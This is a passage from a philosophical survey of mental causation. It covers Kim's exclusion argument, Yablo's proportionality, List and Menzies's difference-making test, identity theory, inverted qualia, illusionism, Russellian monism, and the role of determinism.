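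On role functionalism, pain is the property of having some state or other that fills the role. The cook and the Martian can share that property, which is why most non-reductive physicalists prefer this version. But the firing of the C-fibres seems to be enough to open the hand, so the property of having *some* state that opens hands seems to add nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim concluded that physicalists who think pain has many realizers must either deny that pain is a genuine property, one that makes a causal difference, or identify it with physical properties.

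Functionalists conceive of the mind in causal terms, so if there is no mental causation, their conception is mistaken (Crane 1992). Role functionalists have therefore looked for a way a role property could be a cause even though its realizer is sufficient for the effect.

### A pigeon that pecks at red things

In 1992 Stephen Yablo used the example of a trained pigeon to argue that something can be sufficient for an effect without causing it. The pigeon pecks at red things of any shade and at nothing else. Someone shows it a crimson patch, and it pecks.

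A pigeon that responds to red pecks at a crimson patch. The patch's being crimson was enough to make it peck, but its being red also mattered, so a sufficient cause doesn't exclude every other cause. Saying that the pigeon pecked because the patch was crimson includes an irrelevant detail, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

Yablo's remedy is to require that causes be proportional to their effects, with enough detail and no more. Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, states the requirement exactly, using two notions. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. And one state is part of another, in the relevant sense, if adding detail to it gives the other. Being red is part of being crimson, and drinking hemlock is part of guzzling it. A cause must then satisfy two conditions:

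- None of its own parts screens it off from the effect.
- It screens off everything that it is part of.

Being crimson fails the first condition, because the pigeon would still have pecked at a patch that was red but not crimson. Being red passes both. It passes the first because the pigeon would have ignored a patch that was coloured but not red, and the second because being red screens off being crimson.

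Yablo thinks pain is related to its neural realizer as red is related to scarlet: the first is a general property and the second is a more specific version of it. Suppose a cook winces in pain, and would still have winced if the same pain had had a different realizer. The pain then screens off the realizer, so the pain is the better candidate for the cause of the wince.

Yablo compares a possible cause only with its parts and the larger states it belongs to. Without this restriction, the motor command that comes a moment after the pain would disqualify the pain as a cause, since the command would open the hand even if the pain had never occurred. By the same reasoning, any later link in a causal chain would disqualify the earlier ones. Bertrand Russell used an argument of this kind against the whole idea of a cause, but Yablo takes it as a reason not to compare a cause with every other state.

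Some critics reject the comparison with colours. *Crimson brain, red mind* objects that different shades of the same colour exclude each other, whereas the physical states that underlie a mental state (its realizers) need not. A patch can't be both crimson and scarlet all over, but a creature could apparently have two realizers of pain at once. The objection may show that pain is not related to neurons exactly as red is to crimson. But it doesn't affect the point that the wince would still have happened with a different realizer, since that point can be made without the comparison.

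### Two conditions and a monkey's intention

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), rely only on what would have happened in other situations. On their account, the presence of a property F makes a difference to the presence of a property G if both of these statements are true:

1. If F were present, G would be present.
2. If F were absent, G would be absent.

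They illustrate this with a drug that cures an illness at doses of 150 milligrams or more. A patient takes exactly 150 and recovers. "A dose above 50 milligrams" fails the first condition, because a patient who took 100 would have stayed ill. "A dose of exactly 150" fails the second, because a patient who took 200 would also have recovered. "A dose of at least 150" meets both conditions, so it is what made the difference to the patient's recovery.

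On Lewis's standard theory of such "if" statements, the first condition is automatically true whenever F and G both occur, because the actual situation is closer to itself than any other is. "A dose above 50 milligrams" would then pass, because the patient did take such a dose and recovered. List and Menzies avoid this by also considering situations that differ from the actual one only in ways that don't matter. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, objects that they never explain how to decide which differences matter, which leaves them free to adjust the results.

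Their main example comes from research on prosthetic limbs for paralysed people, which Woodward had already brought into the debate. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded individual neurons in the parietal reach region of monkeys' brains, which encodes plans to reach for particular targets, such as a piece of fruit. They wrote a program that matched patterns of firing to the reaches that followed. The program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

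The program used average firing rates, measured in spikes per second. Many different sequences of spikes have the same average, so many detailed neural patterns can realize one intention. When a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit and does so, one particular pattern realizes the intention. List and Menzies ask whether the intention or the pattern caused the reach.

The intention meets both conditions, because the monkey reaches for the fruit when it has the intention and doesn't when it lacks it. The particular pattern fails the second, because without it a slightly different pattern would have realized the same intention and the monkey would still have reached. So the intention is the cause, even though the pattern was sufficient for the reach.

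Kim would not accept this test, because he held that a cause produces its effect and that producing is a stronger relation than dependence. List and Menzies reply that neither Kim nor Elizabeth Anscombe, whose account he followed, explained what producing is. If producing an effect only means being sufficient for it, then producing isn't causation. A man's taking contraceptive pills is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, but the pills make no difference, since he wouldn't have become pregnant anyway.

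If causation is production, which Beebee describes as a local process or a transfer, then the neurons are better candidates than the intention for what moved the arm. The reply to Kim is therefore only as strong as the case for treating causes as difference-makers.

### Three realizers of one intention

A small example shows how much depends on the wiring. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for the fruit whenever two of its neurons fire at an average of 20 spikes per second. Three patterns have that average:

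- N₁: the neurons fire at 30 and 10 spikes per second.
- N₂: both fire at 20.
- N₃: they fire at 10 and 30.

When the monkey lacks the intention, the average is 5 and the arm stays still. On this occasion the pattern is N₁ and the monkey reaches. The laws are deterministic, so in these surroundings each pattern has only one possible outcome. The table gives four ways the rest of the monkey's brain might respond.

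| Patterns that lead to the reach | Could N₂ or N₃ have occurred as easily as N₁? | Does the intention make the difference? | Does N₁ make the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N₁, N₂ and N₃ | Yes | Yes | No |
| N₁ only | Yes | No | Yes |
| N₁ only | No, only in more remote situations | Yes | Yes |
| N₁ and N₂ | Yes | No | No |

In the first row, the muscles respond only to the average, so the reach does not depend on how the neurons realize the intention. List and Menzies call such a causal relation realization-insensitive. The intention causes the reach and N₁ does not, so the mental state excludes the neural one as a cause. They call this downwards exclusion, and it is the reverse of what Kim expected.

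The second row is the case Kim had in mind. The reach depends on the exact pattern, so a monkey with the same intention but a different pattern could easily have failed to reach. Similarly, if a pigeon pecked only at crimson things, the redness of a patch would no longer cause it to peck.

In the third row, both states are causes. The intention counts as one because, in nearby situations, the monkey has it only when N₁ realizes it. N₁ counts as one because the monkey would not have reached with any other pattern. This row is a counterexample to a revised exclusion principle, on which a state and its realizer never both make the difference to one effect. List and Menzies conclude that the principle is contingent and holds in some systems but not others, whereas Kim had thought it close to true by definition.

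In the last row, neither the intention nor N₁ makes the difference. The intention is too general, because N₃ would not have led to a reach, and N₁ is too specific, because N₂ would also have led to one. Having either N₁ or N₂ makes the difference. A test of this kind could therefore show that the mental categories people ordinarily use don't match the causes of what they do.

List and Menzies think causal claims in psychology and similar sciences usually assume that the details of the realizer don't matter, so the first row should be typical. The monkey recordings do not settle this. The program was wrong about a third of the time, which could be due to noise or unrecorded neurons, but also to details of the firing that the averages leave out.

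They also limit their treatment to deterministic causation, the case at issue here. Determinism does not count against the intention in the first row. The same laws lead to a reach from N₁, N₂ or N₃, but not from a pattern with an average of 5, so the reach depended on the average and not on the exact pattern. The intention looks idle if we consider only N₁, because the reach can be calculated from N₁ and the laws without mentioning the intention. Comparing different starting states also avoids having to hold the neurons fixed while removing the intention.

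Jäger describes a case in which the two conditions give the wrong answer. Scientists put a crimson disk and a blue disk in a box, take one out at random, and show it to the pigeon. It is crimson, and the pigeon pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. Being crimson therefore meets both conditions, although the pigeon is no more sensitive to the shade than before. A neural pattern could meet them in the same way if the monkey happened to have no other means of forming the intention at that moment.

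Jäger's repair draws on Yablo. It adds that a state is not a cause if some more general state that it guarantees would have been enough without it, leaving aside artificial combinations such as "red or with a worm attached". Being crimson fails this test because being red would have been enough. On Jäger's full theory, the exclusion principle is true after all, but the mental state can still be the cause rather than the physical one. The claim that the principle is contingent is therefore less secure than the claim that mental states can be causes.

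### Does this break causal closure?

If the intention excludes its realizer, the movement of the monkey's arm seems to have no physical cause. Bermúdez and Cahen (2015) argue in *Mental Causation and Exclusion* that closure then fails in nearly every case of mental causation. Since closure is a large part of the case for physicalism, they think non-reductive physicalists need to keep it.

One answer, which Menzies gives in his paper in the same journal issue, is to accept that physical effects need not always have physical difference-making causes. Bermúdez and Cahen object, following Kim, that a complete account of the physical world would then have to mention non-physical causes, perhaps even souls. The comparison with souls seems unfair to Menzies. In the example, N₁ leads to the reach by ordinary physical laws, and nothing interferes with the neurons. The reach lacks only a cause that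 is both physical and no more specific than it needs to be.

Menzies could instead restate closure so that it requires only a *sufficient* physical antecedent for every physical effect, which N₁ is. Bermúdez and Cahen reply that closure is supposed to ensure that physics can explain every physical event. If the intention explains the reach, physics does not explain it. If N₁ explains it, an event can explain something that would have happened without it, which goes against a common view of explanation.

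This is the best of the three answers, and the objection to it is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the reach has only one correct explanation. The intention explains why the monkey reached for the fruit instead of sitting still, while N₁ explains how the signal got from the brain to the arm. The explanation in terms of the intention may still be a physical one, since the average firing rate in the example is a physical quantity and makes the difference to the reach. But if the intention is identical to that average, the defence is a form of identity theory, at least for monkeys. A non-reductive physicalist has to say that other creatures realize the intention in ways that have no such quantity in common.

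The remaining answer is that all mental causes fit the third row of the table, so the intention and N₁ are both causes and closure survives in its original form. Bermúdez and Cahen point out that this would require no nearby situation to contain the same mental state with a different realizer and the same effect. That requirement is in tension with the main reason for being a non-reductive physicalist. Terence Horgan has suggested that even one person's nervous system, with the structure it has at a single moment, might be able to realize the same mental state in many ways.

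### Properties that people define by their effects

Beebee thinks that difference-making is a promising answer to Kim, but that role functionalists face a separate problem. They define pain partly by what it causes, and properties defined that way pass the difference-making test too easily.

In Molière's play, a doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. Falling asleep does depend on having taken something with that power, but listing the power as a cause in addition to the chemistry counts the same cause twice. Beebee makes the same point with a cat called Fang, who treads on the "k" key of a keyboard. Suppose a "letter-maker" is anything in a state that typically makes letters appear on the screen. Fang is a letter-maker, and if he hadn't been one just then, no "k" would have appeared. But his paw on the key caused the letter,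 and his being a letter-maker contributed nothing.

If pain is the property of having a state that typically makes people wince and let go, it seems similar to being a letter-maker. "The cook let go because of the pain" would then be almost as empty as "the accident killed him because it was fatal". It would say slightly more, because someone can be in pain and keep still, as Beebee sometimes does during a blood test. But Fang could also have been a letter-maker and trodden on a broken key without producing a letter, so the problem remains even though the typical effect can fail to occur.

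The problem comes from how role functionalists define pain, so changing the theory of causation is not enough to solve it. Functionalists could try to show that role properties have causal powers like any other property, which is the subset view. Or they could concede that role properties are not causes but claim that they still explain what people do, which is program explanation.

### The subset view

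Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson defend the subset view, on which a mental state's causal powers are some of the powers of its realizer. C-fibre firing can make the cook wince and let go, and can also register on a nearby electrode. The Martian's silicon state can make the Martian wince and let go, and perhaps also warm a circuit. Pain has only the powers that have to do with being in pain, which the two states share. The cook lets go because of a single power that belongs to both the pain and the firing, so they do not compete as causes. Beebee allows that such a view might escape the objection that it counts causes twice.

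Baysan (2016), in *An Argument for Power Inheritance*, derives the view from two assumptions. One is that the realizer guarantees the mental state, at least by the laws of nature. The other is that a property has a given power just when, by those laws, everything with the property has the power. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Everything with firing C-fibres, in suitable surroundings, is in pain.
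2. Pain has the power to make one cry, so everything in pain can cry.
3. So everything with firing C-fibres can cry.
4. So C-fibre firing has the power to make one cry.

The same reasoning applies to any power that pain has, so the realizer has all of them.

List and Menzies reject this conclusion because, on their account, the realizer is often too specific to be a cause. Baysan answers that the pain and the firing can both give the cook the same power, even if only one of them is proportional to the crying. The subset view and the difference-making account could then both be right, since they would be answers to different questions.

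The serious objection to the subset view is that it seems to turn mental causation into physical causation. If every power of the pain is a power of the firing, the pain does nothing that the neurons don't do. Baysan says that if this worry is justified, the fault may lie with non-reductive physicalism and not with the claim about powers. That seems right, but it does not answer Morris and Kim, who complained that the pain makes no causal contribution of its own.

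### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit concede more. In their example, a conductor is annoyed because someone in the audience coughed. It was Fred, so Fred's coughing produced the annoyance. But "someone coughed" is a good explanation because it conveys that Mary's or Harry's coughing would have had the same result. Jackson and Pettit say that this more general fact "programmes" for the effect, because it ensures that some particular cough will produce it.

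Pain could explain the cook's behaviour in the same way. The cook's pain ensures that some neural state will make the hand let go, whichever state that is. A description of the C-fibres leaves this out. Citing the pain also rules out other explanations, such as that the cook is acting in a play or looking for sympathy.

In later work, Jackson and Pettit say that a functional property is causally relevant but not "efficacious", meaning that it does not produce the effect. Beebee objects that an explanatory role is not a causal one. Jackson and Pettit once describe such a property as "perfectly inert", and Jackson has since written that functional properties do no causing. If so, program explanation conflicts with the claim it was supposed to defend.

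Beebee is willing to accept this result for mental properties, and argues that people would lose less than they fear. A friend can make Sally hurry by telling her that her train leaves in twenty minutes. This changes Sally's belief, and with it the state of her neurons, even though the friend knows nothing about neurons. Beebee also follows Lewis in treating a pain as an essentially neural event, so on her view the event still moves the hand. But she gives up the claim that it moves the hand because it is a pain.

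### Does the hurting do anything?

All of these accounts are about the role of pain, so they cover how a burn feels only if the feeling is part of that role.

Functionalists hold that to hurt is to be in a state that plays a certain causal role. When a cook grabs a hot handle, the pain draws the cook's attention, makes the cook want it to stop, leaves a memory and a fear of hot handles, and leads the cook to believe and say that it hurts. Functionalists think that if a state did all of this, nothing about pain would be missing. Anyone who seems to imagine such a state without the hurt, they argue, has probably imagined only part of the role, such as the wincing and the letting go. On this view, if the role makes a difference to what the cook does, the hurting does too.

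A critic thinks that a state could fill the whole role of pain and feel different, or feel like nothing. Suppose there could be a second cook in whom the state that fills this role feels the way an itch feels to the first cook. The second cook would still let go, run the hand under cold water, and say "that hurt". Yablo's reasoning about the pigeon, which keeps pain's neural realizer from displacing it as the cause, would then also count against the feeling. The hand would have opened whichever feeling accompanied the role, so the particular feeling made no difference, just as the particular shade of red made no difference to the pigeon's pecking.

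A critic might hold that the laws of nature tie each role to one feeling, so that the second cook exists only in remote situations with different laws. In all nearby situations, the cook would then have the feeling exactly when the role is filled, so the feeling could pass List and Menzies's test. But the rule-generated label "conscious" in the toy calculation passed a similar test, so passing would not show that the feeling did anything.

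List and Menzies do not try to rule out dualism in every possible world, since they do not think physicalists should call it logically impossible. They treat the mind's dependence on the brain as a fact about worlds like ours. Baysan's argument has a similar limit. If everyone with a certain feeling has firing C-fibres, then everyone with that feeling can cry, whether or not the feeling contributes. Baysan therefore applies the argument's principle only to properties that have causal powers, so the argument can't show that the feeling has any.

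These accounts therefore work better for intentions than for feelings. A monkey's intention to reach for a piece of fruit is plausibly just a state that guides its arm towards the fruit, with no obvious further quality to explain. For pain, a functionalist has to argue separately that the functional role includes the hurting, and no theory of causation provides that argument. Kim drew a similar distinction between intentions and feelings.

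The critic's position also has a problem. If a state could fill the role without hurting, then filling the role is enough to make the cook believe "I am in pain" and say so. The critic must then explain how the cook knows that the burn hurts, given that the cook would be just as sure if it didn't.

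## Identifying consciousness with something physics already describes

Identity theorists hold that pain is neural activity, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. They reject the assumption that the feeling accompanies the brain state. Critics of functionalism rely on that assumption when they imagine a cook whose burns feel like itches. When lightning splits a tree, nobody asks whether the lightning or the discharge did it, because they are the same event. Likewise, if pain is neural activity, it causes whatever that activity causes.

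If that is right, neither of the main arguments applies. Kim's exclusion principle limits the number of distinct causes an effect can have, and an identity theorist counts only one cause of the cook's letting go. Georgiev's subtraction compares a brain that has experiences with the same brain lacking them. If the experience Ψ is the brain activity Φ, no brain can have Φ and lack Ψ. In the toy system, x and x₁ would be two names for the same quantity, so nobody could find out what x₁ contributes by deleting it and keeping x.

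### Georgiev's second theorem

According to Georgiev's Theorem 2, a mind identical to a deterministic brain has effects but no free will. As in the subtraction argument, the starting states of the brain and the world fix everything that happens later. But now Φ(t) = Ψ(t) at every time, so the starting state of the mind, Ψ(0), helps fix what happens. The subtraction cannot show otherwise, because the link between mind and brain is now just Φ(t) = Φ(t), which cannot be removed.

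Georgiev allows that the mind may be only part of the brain, and the proof then needs care. Suppose the toy system has a fourth quantity, y, with y′ = x. It adds up x over time, as an odometer adds up a car's speed. If y starts at 0, it reaches 0.1 after one step of 0.1 and 0.22 after two. Starting y at 5 instead would not change x, x′ or x″, because y does not appear in their equations. If the cook's pain were identical to something like y, it would be physical and included in the equations, but it would not move the hand. An identity theorist therefore also needs evidence that the neural activity in question drives behaviour, as C-fibre firing does in the philosophers' example.

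### Are atoms conscious too?

Georgiev reasons that if the brain is an experience, then its atoms are experiential, and so are similar atoms elsewhere. By his figures, the brain is 74.4 per cent oxygen by mass, 12.1 per cent carbon and 10.6 per cent hydrogen, and other living matter consists of the same elements. He considers limiting experience to the elements found in brains but rejects this because all elements consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. He therefore accepts panexperientialism, the view that the physical world consists of conscious experiences.

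Ordinary identity theorists reject this step. If pain is C-fibre firing, then every case of C-fibre firing is a pain, but it doesn't follow that an oxygen atom in a C-fibre has or is an experience. Similarly, a queue is just people standing in a line, but no person in it is a queue. Georgiev's conclusion also requires the premise that experiences can consist only of experiences. He comes close to stating it when he agrees with the psychologist William James that minds could evolve only if nature already contained "mind dust". That premise is a reason to accept panexperientialism, but it doesn't follow from the identity of mind and brain.

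Georgiev holds that "brain" is a label for something whose real nature is mental. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, hold a similar view. They start from Kim's argument that the mind is powerless unless it is identical to something physical, and use it to support an idealist identity, on which a living body is how a conscious subject appears from outside. They infer that an AI is not conscious because it does not produce and maintain its own body.

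### Kim's method: define, find, identify

Early identity theorists argued that if pain occurs whenever C-fibres fire, it is simpler to say that pain is the firing than to assume two things and an unexplained link between them.

Kim wanted more from a reduction. He thought that it should explain why a given brain state goes with a given mental state, and that merely declaring the two identical dismisses the question. His method has three steps:

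1. Define the mental state by its causal role.
2. Find the physical state that fills this role in the creature concerned.
3. Identify the creature's being in the mental state, on that occasion, with its being in the physical state.

When a monkey reaches for a piece of fruit, its intention is a state that typically results from seeing and wanting the fruit and guides the arm towards it. If researchers find that a certain pattern of firing has these causes and effects, then for the monkey, having the intention is having that pattern. The pattern comes with an intention because it does the job by which we define an intention.

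Kim thought this works for beliefs, desires and intentions, because he considered it incoherent to deny beliefs to a system that functions and behaves exactly as people do. Andrew Melnyk, who reviewed Kim's 2005 book, replies that philosophers have described apparent counterexamples. One is Block's imaginary machine that talks like a person by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list. Kim could answer that this machine behaves as people do but does not function as they do.

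### The colour that is left over

Kim thought that feelings fail at step 1, because no causal role captures what they are like. Colour is the clearest example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes variants of a case from John Locke, in which ripe tomatoes give someone the colour experiences that cucumbers normally give, and vice versa.

Suppose hues form a circle, with red at 0°, yellow at 90°, green at 180° and blue at 270°. Two cooks look at the same vegetables and fruit. Wherever the first cook has an experience at angle h, the second has one at 180° − h.

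| | Tomato | Orange | Lemon | Cucumber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cook | 0° (red) | 45° (orange) | 90° (yellow) | 180° (green) |
| Second cook | 180° (green) | 135° (yellowish green) | 90° (yellow) | 0° (red) |

For both cooks, the tomato and the orange are 45° apart, and the orange and the cucumber are 135° apart. Each cook learned as a child to call tomatoes "red". They pick the same ripe tomatoes, and both say an orange looks more like a tomato than like a cucumber. A definition in terms of causes and effects can capture the distances in each row, but not which row describes which cook.

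Human colour experience is less symmetrical than this circle, so an actual swap might show up in behaviour. Kim could reply that someone might experience entirely different qualities that stand in the same relations to one another. He makes a similar point about pain by imagining an itch that plays pain's role. He relies on swapped qualities rather than missing ones because he regards zombies as incoherent.

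Kim concluded that the similarities and differences between experiences are reducible, because they show up in behaviour, and that these are what matter for thinking. He held that the intrinsic qualities of experiences are a "mental residue" with no effects. On this account, a cook can tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones because they look different, and the particular way red looks contributes nothing. Kim titled his book *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* because he thought physicalism was true of everything except this residue.

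### A gap between concepts

Most identity theorists would reply that Kim has mistaken a gap between two ways of thinking about experience for a gap in the world. Joseph Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) describes the difficulty they face. People can apparently imagine heat without moving molecules, and pain without C-fibre firing. But if heat is the motion of molecules and pain is C-fibre firing, these identities hold in every possible world, so people must be imagining something impossible.

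The philosopher Saul Kripke thought we could explain away the impression that heat could exist without moving molecules, but not the impression that pain could exist without the brain state it is identified with. Someone who seems to imagine heat without moving molecules is really imagining something else that feels hot. That explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

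Identity theorists therefore look for a different explanation, and many find it in how people think about pain. A person can think of pain by recognising it when it comes or by its place in the nervous system, and can recognise it well while knowing nothing about nerves. Similarly, a guest may recognise the woman who brought the soup and know from the menu that the cook is called Alice, without knowing that they are the same person. The guest can coherently imagine Alice at home while the woman stands at the table, but if the woman is Alice, this could not happen.

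Melnyk replies to Kim that imagining an itch that plays the role of pain shows at most that nobody can derive that role from the concept of pain. We might still discover that pain itself is a functional state.

This explains why the two would seem separable even if they were identical, but it doesn't show that they are identical. Kim doubted that any evidence could show it. Scientists often accept a hypothesis because it would best explain what they observe, but Kim held that an identity explains nothing further. If C-fibre firing explains why the hand opens, "pain is C-fibre firing" only lets us restate that explanation in terms of pain.

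Melnyk answers that a theory with one kind of thing is simpler than a theory with two, and that simplicity counts in its favour even if the identity explains nothing. A theorist who treats pain and neural activity as separate must also accept basic laws that link them, which the identity theorist doesn't need. This is a good reason to prefer identity when both theories account for the same facts. A dualist will say that they don't, because the identity theory leaves out the fact of how a burn feels.

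### Pain in other creatures

The best-known objection to the identity theory is multiple realizability, the idea that different physical states can realize the same mental state, as when a Martian made of silicon feels pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the claim that pain is C-fibre firing with the claim that a mass of one kilogram is a mass of about 2.2 pounds. Nothing could have one mass without the other, so if pain were C-fibre firing, no creature could be in pain without it. The mere possibility of a Martian in pain without C-fibres would therefore refute the identity.

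Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that an identity theorist who equates pain with a brain state must find one physical and chemical state that the brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs could all be in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. He granted that evolution might have produced the same state wherever it produced pain, but called this an ambitious hypothesis.

Kim credited the objection with making non-reductive physicalism "the new orthodoxy" but complained that the objection's supporters had not worked out its implications. He responded by dividing pain, like jade, into different kinds. The cook's pain then has the effects of C-fibre firing and the Martian's has the effects of its silicon state, so the objection does not leave pain without effects.

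On this view, the cook and the Martian share no single property of being in pain. If their pains feel alike, that likeness needs an explanation. Block objects in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground* that the picture of reduction common to Kim, Lewis and Chalmers neglects ground, the question of what makes a state the mental state it is. An identity theorist can look for a more abstract physical property that both states have, or deny that the two pains feel the same. Asking the cook and the Martian would not settle whether they do, since both would say "that hurts" in either case.

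### Denying that anything is left over

Illusionists think Kim's residue does not exist. They accept that people see tomatoes, suffer burns and talk about both, but they deny that experiences have intrinsic qualities that could be swapped while everything else stayed the same. They say introspection misleads people into believing in such qualities. Dennett, who defended a view of this kind, called the inverted-qualia thought experiment one of philosophy's "most virulent memes".

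On this view, Georgiev's two cases do not differ, because the qualities he removes in case 2 were already missing in case 1. Kim's argument also leaves no part of the experience without effects, because the experience is nothing more than its causal role.

Voltage offers a parallel, because only differences in voltage drive a current. Adding ten volts to every point in an isolated circuit would not change how it behaves, and physicists do not conclude that each wire has a true voltage with no effect. An illusionist can likewise say that the differences among one cook's experiences all match those among the other's, and that there is no further fact about which cook really sees red.

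The parallel fails in one respect, because nobody seems to be directly aware of an absolute voltage, whereas the redness of a tomato seems to be right in front of the person looking at it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the existence of qualia "seems indisputable" to introspection. Illusionists must explain why it seems so without appealing to the qualities themselves. They usually say that for something to seem red is for the brain to represent it in a certain way and produce the corresponding beliefs. Their opponents reply that the seeming is itself an experience with a quality, so illusionism assumes what it denies. Two of these opponents, Bekkers and Ciaunica, call illusionism coherent but think it gives up the most certain thing anyone knows.

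### What the equations leave out

Russellian monists, unlike illusionists, hold that the qualities of experience are real. They propose that these qualities underlie the behaviour that the equations of physics describe. A fragile glass is one that would break if struck, and it must have some other feature that makes it fragile, such as the way its atoms are bonded. Russellian monists think that something must likewise make a negatively charged particle repel other negatively charged particles. The equations leave this out, just as Georgiev's toy equation gives the rate at which x changes without specifying what quantity x stands for.

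Consciousness could be the missing thing that underlies physical properties. A feeling seems to be more than its effects, so Kim could not define it by its causal role. If simple experiences underlie charge and mass, experience is involved whenever anything moves. This version of the view is called Russellian panpsychism.

Howell (2014), in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*, sets out three ways in which the view might answer Kim before arguing that they all fail:

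- There is only one property, the experience, and the laws of nature give it certain effects. Nothing competes with it.
- Physical properties could not exist without something underlying them, so they are not sufficient by themselves. Closure survives, because every physical event still has a physical cause.
- A disposition and its basis are too closely connected to compete, as a glass's fragility does not compete with the bonds between its atoms.

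Russellian monists can also resist Georgiev's subtraction. On their view, removing the experience would remove whatever has the charge, so the particles could not behave as before.

### Swapping the feelings

Howell replies that experiences can change places even if nobody can remove them. He writes R for felt redness and G for felt greenness, and describes three possible worlds:

- World 1: R underlies negative charge.
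- World 2: G underlies negative charge, and R underlies a kind of spin, a different physical property.
- World 3: either R or G can underlie negative charge, and the same laws apply to both.

R feels the same in worlds 1 and 2 but has different effects in each. In world 3, R and G feel different but have the same effects. A property's effects therefore seem to depend on something other than how it feels. If R replaced G in some of the particles of world 3, every particle would move as before, and Georgiev's subtraction would again give zero. Howell compares the feeling to the colour of a red brick that breaks a window. The redness belongs to the brick but plays no part in breaking the glass.

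One objection is that the argument proves too much. Barack Obama had the powers of the US president, even though Mitt Romney has them in some other possible world. Howell agrees that Obama had the powers but denies that he had them just by being Obama, since he could have been Obama without them. He thinks the same holds for R and the powers of negative charge.

Alter and Coleman (2019), in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, reply that causes need not guarantee their effects in every possible world. A spark can cause a fire even though, under different laws, the same spark would have done nothing. Similarly, R might underlie negative charge in the actual world because of a law that could have been different, and still contribute to everything that charge does here.

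The reply shows that R can be a cause, which Howell grants, but it is less clear that the reply gives R's redness a part in the effect. Howell thinks something about R must make it able to underlie charge. If a Russellian monist says that nothing about R does this and the law simply assigns it the role, one could just as well say that the particle simply has its charge, with nothing underlying it. Russellian monism would then lose its motivation.

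Howell accepts that one version of Russellian monism escapes his argument. If felt redness had to bring certain powers with it in every possible world, worlds 1, 2 and 3 could not all be possible. But many people become Russellian monists because they can conceive of zombies and infer that physicalism is false. They can also conceive of a feeling without any physical powers, as Descartes did. If that doesn't show that such a feeling is possible, a physicalist can reply that conceiving of zombies may not show that zombies are possible either. Hashemi (2024), in *A Panpsychist Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, reports Alter and Coleman's answer that Russellian monists can explain why people wrongly think zombies are possible. People do not know the inner nature of physical things, so they cannot see that it rules out zombies.

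Hashemi's own solution treats the physical and the felt as two aspects of one property, as the same drawing can be seen as a duck or as a rabbit. The property is the cause, not either aspect alone, and no possible world contains one aspect without the other. But Hashemi also allows that the same property might have different effects in different worlds. If the physical aspect consists in how things behave, it would then vary between worlds while the feeling stayed the same, as in Howell's worlds 1 and 2.

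### From particles to pains

Even if Howell is wrong, and experiences in electrons and quarks have effects because of how they feel, that would not by itself explain the effects of the cook's pain, which is not an experience in an electron or quark. Baysan (2024), in *Does Panpsychism Explain Mental Causation?*, argues that Russellian panpsychists have no better account of the effects of such pain than dualists do.

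Panpsychists usually say that pains inherit their powers from the tiny experiences that make them up. They also reject dualism by appealing to closure and the exclusion principle. On their view, tiny experiences are the sufficient causes of every physical event, including the opening of the cook's hand. If a sufficient cause excludes any other cause, the tiny experiences exclude the pain as a cause. If it doesn't, panpsychists can no longer use the exclusion principle against dualists.

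The panpsychist may say that the pain does not compete with the tiny experiences because they constitute it, as bricks constitute a house. Baysan sees two difficulties. First, the tiny experiences affect particles, and the panpsychist must still show that the pain affects something as large as a hand. Second, the panpsychist must explain how the tiny experiences constitute the pain. Panpsychists do not think the pain of a burn is identical to the experience of any particle, and they have no agreed account of how simple experiences combine into complex ones (the combination problem). A dualist can instead appeal to basic laws that link brain states to pains. If the panpsychist treats constitution as a basic fact, Baysan thinks the two explanations are equally good.

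Anyone who knows how a house's bricks are arranged can work out why the house stands up and keeps out the wind, so nobody thinks that the house and its bricks compete as causes. A dualist's law does not explain in this way how a brain state produces a pain, so panpsychists would have an advantage if they could explain how simple experiences make up the pain of a burn. Panpsychists usually treat the combination problem as a drawback to weigh against their success with mental causation, but Baysan points out that this success depends on solving it.

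## Does determinism itself do any work in the argument?

Most of the replies to Georgiev and Kim so far depend on what pain is or what causes are, and would work equally well whether or not the laws are deterministic. But the worry that the mind does nothing often starts from determinism. If the state of the world a year ago already fixed what the cook's hand would do today, the pain seems to have made no difference.

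### Fixed in advance but not bypassed

Suppose ten dominoes stand in a row, each able to reach only the next, and each falls a tenth of a second after the one before it. Once someone pushes the first, the laws of motion and the positions of the dominoes determine that the tenth will fall 0.9 seconds later. Anyone could work this out before the fifth domino moved. But the fifth still knocks over the sixth, and without it the tenth would stay upright.

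The formula for when the last domino falls, t₁₀ = t₁ + 0.9, has no term for the fifth domino. But 0.9 is the sum of nine delays of 0.1, two of which involve the fifth domino. The formula is true only because every domino between the first and the last is in place.

Now suppose a small lamp lights up when the fifth domino falls. The first push determines both that the lamp will light and that the tenth domino will fall. But if someone unscrewed the bulb, the tenth domino would still fall at the same moment, because the causal chain leading to it runs through the fifth domino and not through the lamp.

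Determinism is true of the dominoes as well as the lamp, so it can't be what makes the lamp idle. To conclude that a pain is idle too, one must also assume that it is neither one of the links between the hot handle and the opening hand nor identical to a link or part of one. An identity theorist thinks the pain is one of the dominoes. On the production view the pain is idle like the lamp, but that follows from the assumptions that it is distinct from the links and absent from the chain, and neither assumption requires deterministic laws.

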